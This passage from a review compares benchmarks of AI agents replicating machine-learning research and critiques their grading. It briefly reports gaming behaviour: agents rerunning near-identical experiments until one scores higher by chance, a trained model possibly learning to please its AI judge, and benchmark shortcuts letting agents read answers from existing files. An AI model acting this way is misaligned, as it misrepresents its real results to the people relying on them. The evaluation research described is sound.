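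Much of this difference comes from the prompts. Without tools, the models on SciReplicate-Bench saw only the description of the algorithm and the function's signature (its name, inputs and outputs). LMR-Bench's standard prompt already included the paper's text and related code. Nearly all of GPT-4o's gain from tools came from access to the code. It scored 26% with the code agent alone and 2% with the paper agent alone. SciReplicate-Bench therefore appears to be a better test of whether a model can find and use code in other files, which most LMR-Bench tasks don't seem to require.

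Xiang and colleagues also measured how closely the reasoning steps in each solution matched those of the original code. Without tools, the models averaged 0.73 out of 1, even though most solved fewer than 10% of the tasks. The researchers explain this gap by saying that models can follow an algorithm's logic but struggle to implement it. GPT-4o did the matching, so this measure also depends on an AI judge.

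AutoExperiment also requires the agent to run the experiment and report its results after restoring the code. The benchmark uses 85 functions from four papers that other researchers had already replicated. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, with a pass rate of 36.5% when one function was missing and 9.6% when two were.

Kim and colleagues interpret the drop from 36.5% to 9.6% as a sign that agents struggle as a task comes closer to writing a project from scratch. But most of the drop would occur even if missing two functions made neither of them harder to write, because the agent has to restore both. An agent that restores any one function 36.5% of the time would restore two unrelated functions 0.365² = 13.3% of the time, which is only a little above the observed rate.

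Tools helped on AutoExperiment as well. GPT-4o passed 8.3% of the tasks when it followed fixed steps and 35.3% when it could choose its own actions. Debugging probably explains part of the gain, since the agents' first attempt crashed 69% of the time and many runs recovered. Kim and colleagues had also installed each project's software in advance, an advantage the LMR-Bench agents may have lacked.

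In a further experiment, Kim and colleagues withheld the paper from agents running GPT-4o. The agents often did fairly well when one function was missing, but the paper became more important as the researchers removed more functions. The surrounding code can evidently give away much of a single function. The LMR-Bench ablation removed code but never the paper, so it can't show how much the models relied on the paper.

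### PaperBench

PaperBench, which OpenAI released in April 2025, covers 20 machine-learning papers that the ICML conference selected for special presentation in 2024. The agent may browse the internet but may not look at the papers' original code. It must write a complete repository with a script that runs every experiment. The script then runs on a fresh machine, which makes it easier to tell real results from numbers the agent typed into a file.

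An AI judge grades the outcome against a rubric that one of the paper's authors helped to write. Each rubric is a tree that divides the project into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in criteria that the agent either meets or doesn't. There are 8,316 of these across the 20 papers. Some concern whether the code looks correct, some whether it ran, and some whether the results support the paper's findings. The score of each larger requirement is a weighted average of the scores below it:

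score = Σ(weight × score of each part) / Σ(weights)

If a project has two parts, with weights of 3 and 1, an agent that earns half the credit for the first and full credit for the second scores (3 × 0.5 + 1 × 1) / 4, or 62.5%. The benchmark's main result is the average score over all 20 papers.

At launch, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 21.0%, o1 scored 13.2% and GPT-4o scored 4.1%. Most models stopped early because they treated the task as finished or a problem as unsolvable. Starace and colleagues then tried a scaffold that prevented early stopping and prompted the models to work in small steps. It raised o1 to 24.4% but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 16.1%, which put o1 ahead.

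Eight people with or studying for a PhD in machine learning also attempted some of the papers. On three papers, the best of three human attempts averaged 41.4% after 48 hours of work, compared with 26.6% for o1. The comparison somewhat favours the humans, because o1's score is the average of its runs, not its best run, and the humans could use AI assistants. o1 scored higher at first but hardly improved after the first hour, and the humans passed it after 24 hours.

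### Two objections to PaperBench

Yan and colleagues argue that PaperBench, which asks agents to reproduce a whole project from scratch, sets "an unrealistic expectation for current LLM agents" and offers little guidance for improving models. They also object that an AI judge without unit tests can't provide an objective and reproducible assessment.

The first objection was already weak in 2025. PaperBench gives agents credit for partly finished projects, and its launch scores ranged from 2.6% to 21.0%, which separated the models clearly. On LMR-Bench with standard prompting, the three models were within one task of each other. PaperBench's rubric also shows which requirements an agent missed, which is useful guidance.

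Later results weakened the objection further, and writing most of a paper's code from scratch is no longer an unrealistic goal. In April 2025, o1 scored 43.4% on Code-Dev, the cheaper version of PaperBench, in which the judge reads the code but nobody runs it. Hu and colleagues later reached 73.7%. Scores from different teams aren't always comparable, since some use fewer papers or shorter runs. *What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025), for example, used a smaller official subset and stopped PaperBench's standard agents after an hour.

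A better argument for small tasks is that they cost less to run. Running o1 for 12 hours on each PaperBench paper cost about $400 per paper, or $8,000 for the full set, not including grading. Few research groups could afford to repeat that many times, whereas repeated runs on LMR-Bench would be cheap.

The objection to the judge is stronger, although Starace and colleagues did test theirs by comparing its verdicts with human grades on attempts at five papers. The judge, o3-mini, had an F1 score of 0.83, compared with 0.73 for GPT-4o and 0.49 for random guessing. F1 combines how often a judge is right when it accepts something with what share of the correct items it accepts.

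With 83% accuracy, the judge gets about one verdict in six wrong. Random errors partly cancel out over hundreds of criteria, but consistent leniency or harshness doesn't. The judge can also give different verdicts on the same work, and Starace and colleagues acknowledge that it is less accurate than a human expert. A difference of a few points between agents on PaperBench could therefore come from the judge.

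The full version of PaperBench reduces this problem because its judge also sees logs and results from running the code, whereas the Code-Dev judge doesn't. The correlation between o1's scores on the two versions was only 0.48. The 73.7% score therefore means that a judge found most of the required code convincing, which is weaker evidence than working experiments would be.

Unit tests like those in LMR-Bench would be hard to add to PaperBench, because each agent decides for itself which functions to write.

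### RE-Bench

Yan and colleagues do not discuss RE-Bench, which came out in 2024. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning engineering tasks and compares agents with human experts working under a time limit. On most tasks, the agent has a function that scores its current solution, so it can try a change and use the score to decide whether to keep it.

LMR-Bench tests whether an agent can reproduce a known answer, while RE-Bench measures how much an agent can improve a solution when nobody knows the best one. An agent that invented a better loss function than DPO would fail the LMR-Bench task because its outputs would differ from the recorded ones. An agent could do well on one benchmark and poorly on the other, since reproduction depends more on careful reading and improvement more on repeated experiments.

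The time limit also affects how agents compare with people. Starace and colleagues note that agents on RE-Bench, like o1 on PaperBench, did better than humans at first but fell behind when both had more time. A single score would not show this reversal. LMR-Bench has no human score, so we can't tell whether 12 out of 28 is better or worse than a researcher would do in the same time.

METR's more recent *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) tests how much AI helps people with this kind of improvement task. Participants had eight hours of active work to make a fine-tuning script run faster, using either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The experiment was a pilot, and its result applies to people working with AI, not to agents working alone.

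### Whether LMR-Bench is the only test of its kind

Yan and colleagues compare LMR-Bench with nine other benchmarks on four features: tasks from published papers, work on whole repositories, unit tests, and a Docker environment for each task. They conclude that only LMR-Bench has all four.

The comparison wrongly lists SWE-bench as having no unit tests. SWE-bench grades each proposed fix by running tests from the software project. The comparison also lists PaperBench as having task-specific Docker environments, although Starace and colleagues describe one standard Ubuntu container for all their agents. Even with these entries corrected, neither benchmark would have all four features, because SWE-bench doesn't use research papers and PaperBench has no unit tests.

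The omission of SciReplicate-Bench matters more, because that benchmark uses published papers, whole repositories and test cases, and gives each task its own Python environment. If that environment doesn't run in Docker, only LMR-Bench has all four features, but the difference has little to do with what the benchmarks measure. AutoExperiment also comes close to having all four, with published papers, partial repositories and a Docker sandbox with each project's software. Its tests run whole experiments instead of single functions.

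Such claims are common in this field. Xiang and colleagues, for example, call SciReplicate-Bench the first benchmark for reproducing algorithms from NLP publications. Short descriptions of other teams' benchmarks are also often unreliable. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (Falck, Sabri and colleagues, 2026) lists LMR-Bench as a test graded by an AI judge and omits its unit tests. LMR-Bench is more usefully distinguished by its use of unit tests, an AI judge and human reviewers on the same functions, which lets readers compare the three.

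### How quickly these tests have aged

Scores on CORE-Bench have risen sharply without a new model. Claude Opus 4.5 initially solved at most 42.2% of the 45 tasks on the *CORE-Bench Hard* leaderboard. The researcher Nicholas Carlini then submitted a scaffold based on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with which the model solved 77.8%. After people corrected grading errors by hand, its score rose to 95.5%, and the leaderboard's maintainers declared the benchmark solved.

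In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) later found errors in 15 of the tasks and shortcuts in 20. In some cases, an agent could read the answer from an existing file without running the code. These faults were hard to notice while agents were too weak to reach them. LMR-Bench could have similar faults that will appear only when stronger models attempt it.

They also built a corrected version with 39 tasks. On this version, GPT-5.4 scored 51.3% in CORE-Agent, the benchmark's original scaffold, and 94.9% in OpenAI's Codex. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100% in CORE-Agent. The same scaffold can evidently work well for one model and limit another. This is a reason for caution about the LMR-Bench agent scores, since all three models tested there used OpenHands.

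Agents that do very well on a benchmark may still fail to run some papers' code. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested agents on 54 papers without repairing the original code. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 fully reproduced 78.0% of the papers. Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex reproduced 35.8%, although GPT-5.3-Codex had scored 97.4% on the corrected CORE-Bench. One reason for the gap is that CORE-Bench uses code that people have already confirmed will run.

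Agents have also improved at replication itself. In August 2026, Falck and colleagues presented Faraday, a 27-billion-parameter model trained to replicate research. It directs GPT-5.5, a much larger model, which writes code for it. Each task gives the agent a paper with one figure removed and an hour to recreate the experiment behind that figure, at a smaller scale if necessary. Faraday beat both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone on 60% of the held-out tasks, which came from scientific fields outside its training.

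That result depends on an AI judge of the same kind that provided the reward during training, so Faraday may partly have learned to produce work that the judge scores highly. Human experts preferred Faraday's work to that of both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers had chosen cases where the judge had already scored Faraday well ahead. All the agents in this 2026 study did worse on more recent papers, and the hardest machine-learning papers to replicate were those on NLP and language models, the field that LMR-Bench covers.

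The results on CORE-Bench and Faraday's tasks are not LMR-Bench scores, and neither are the figures on wider research work in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex tasks that involved writing code to run models.

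Open-ended research remains harder. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers. They did all the engineering without help but made little progress on the questions.

InnovationEval, a test from the research group Epoch AI, had a similar outcome. Agents tried to invent a training method as good as one from a recent paper they had never seen (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). The best attempt, by GPT-5.6 Sol, achieved 15% of the published method's gain after an adjustment for slower training. Both agents also reran nearly identical experiments until one scored higher by chance.

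Part of InnovationEval is closer to what LMR-Bench measures. Owen and Bye also tested newer models that had probably seen the paper in training, and they gave Fable 5 the paper's text. None of these agents matched the original result. They had to turn a known method into a full, working training run, whereas LMR-Bench supplies a description of the missing function and the rest of the project.
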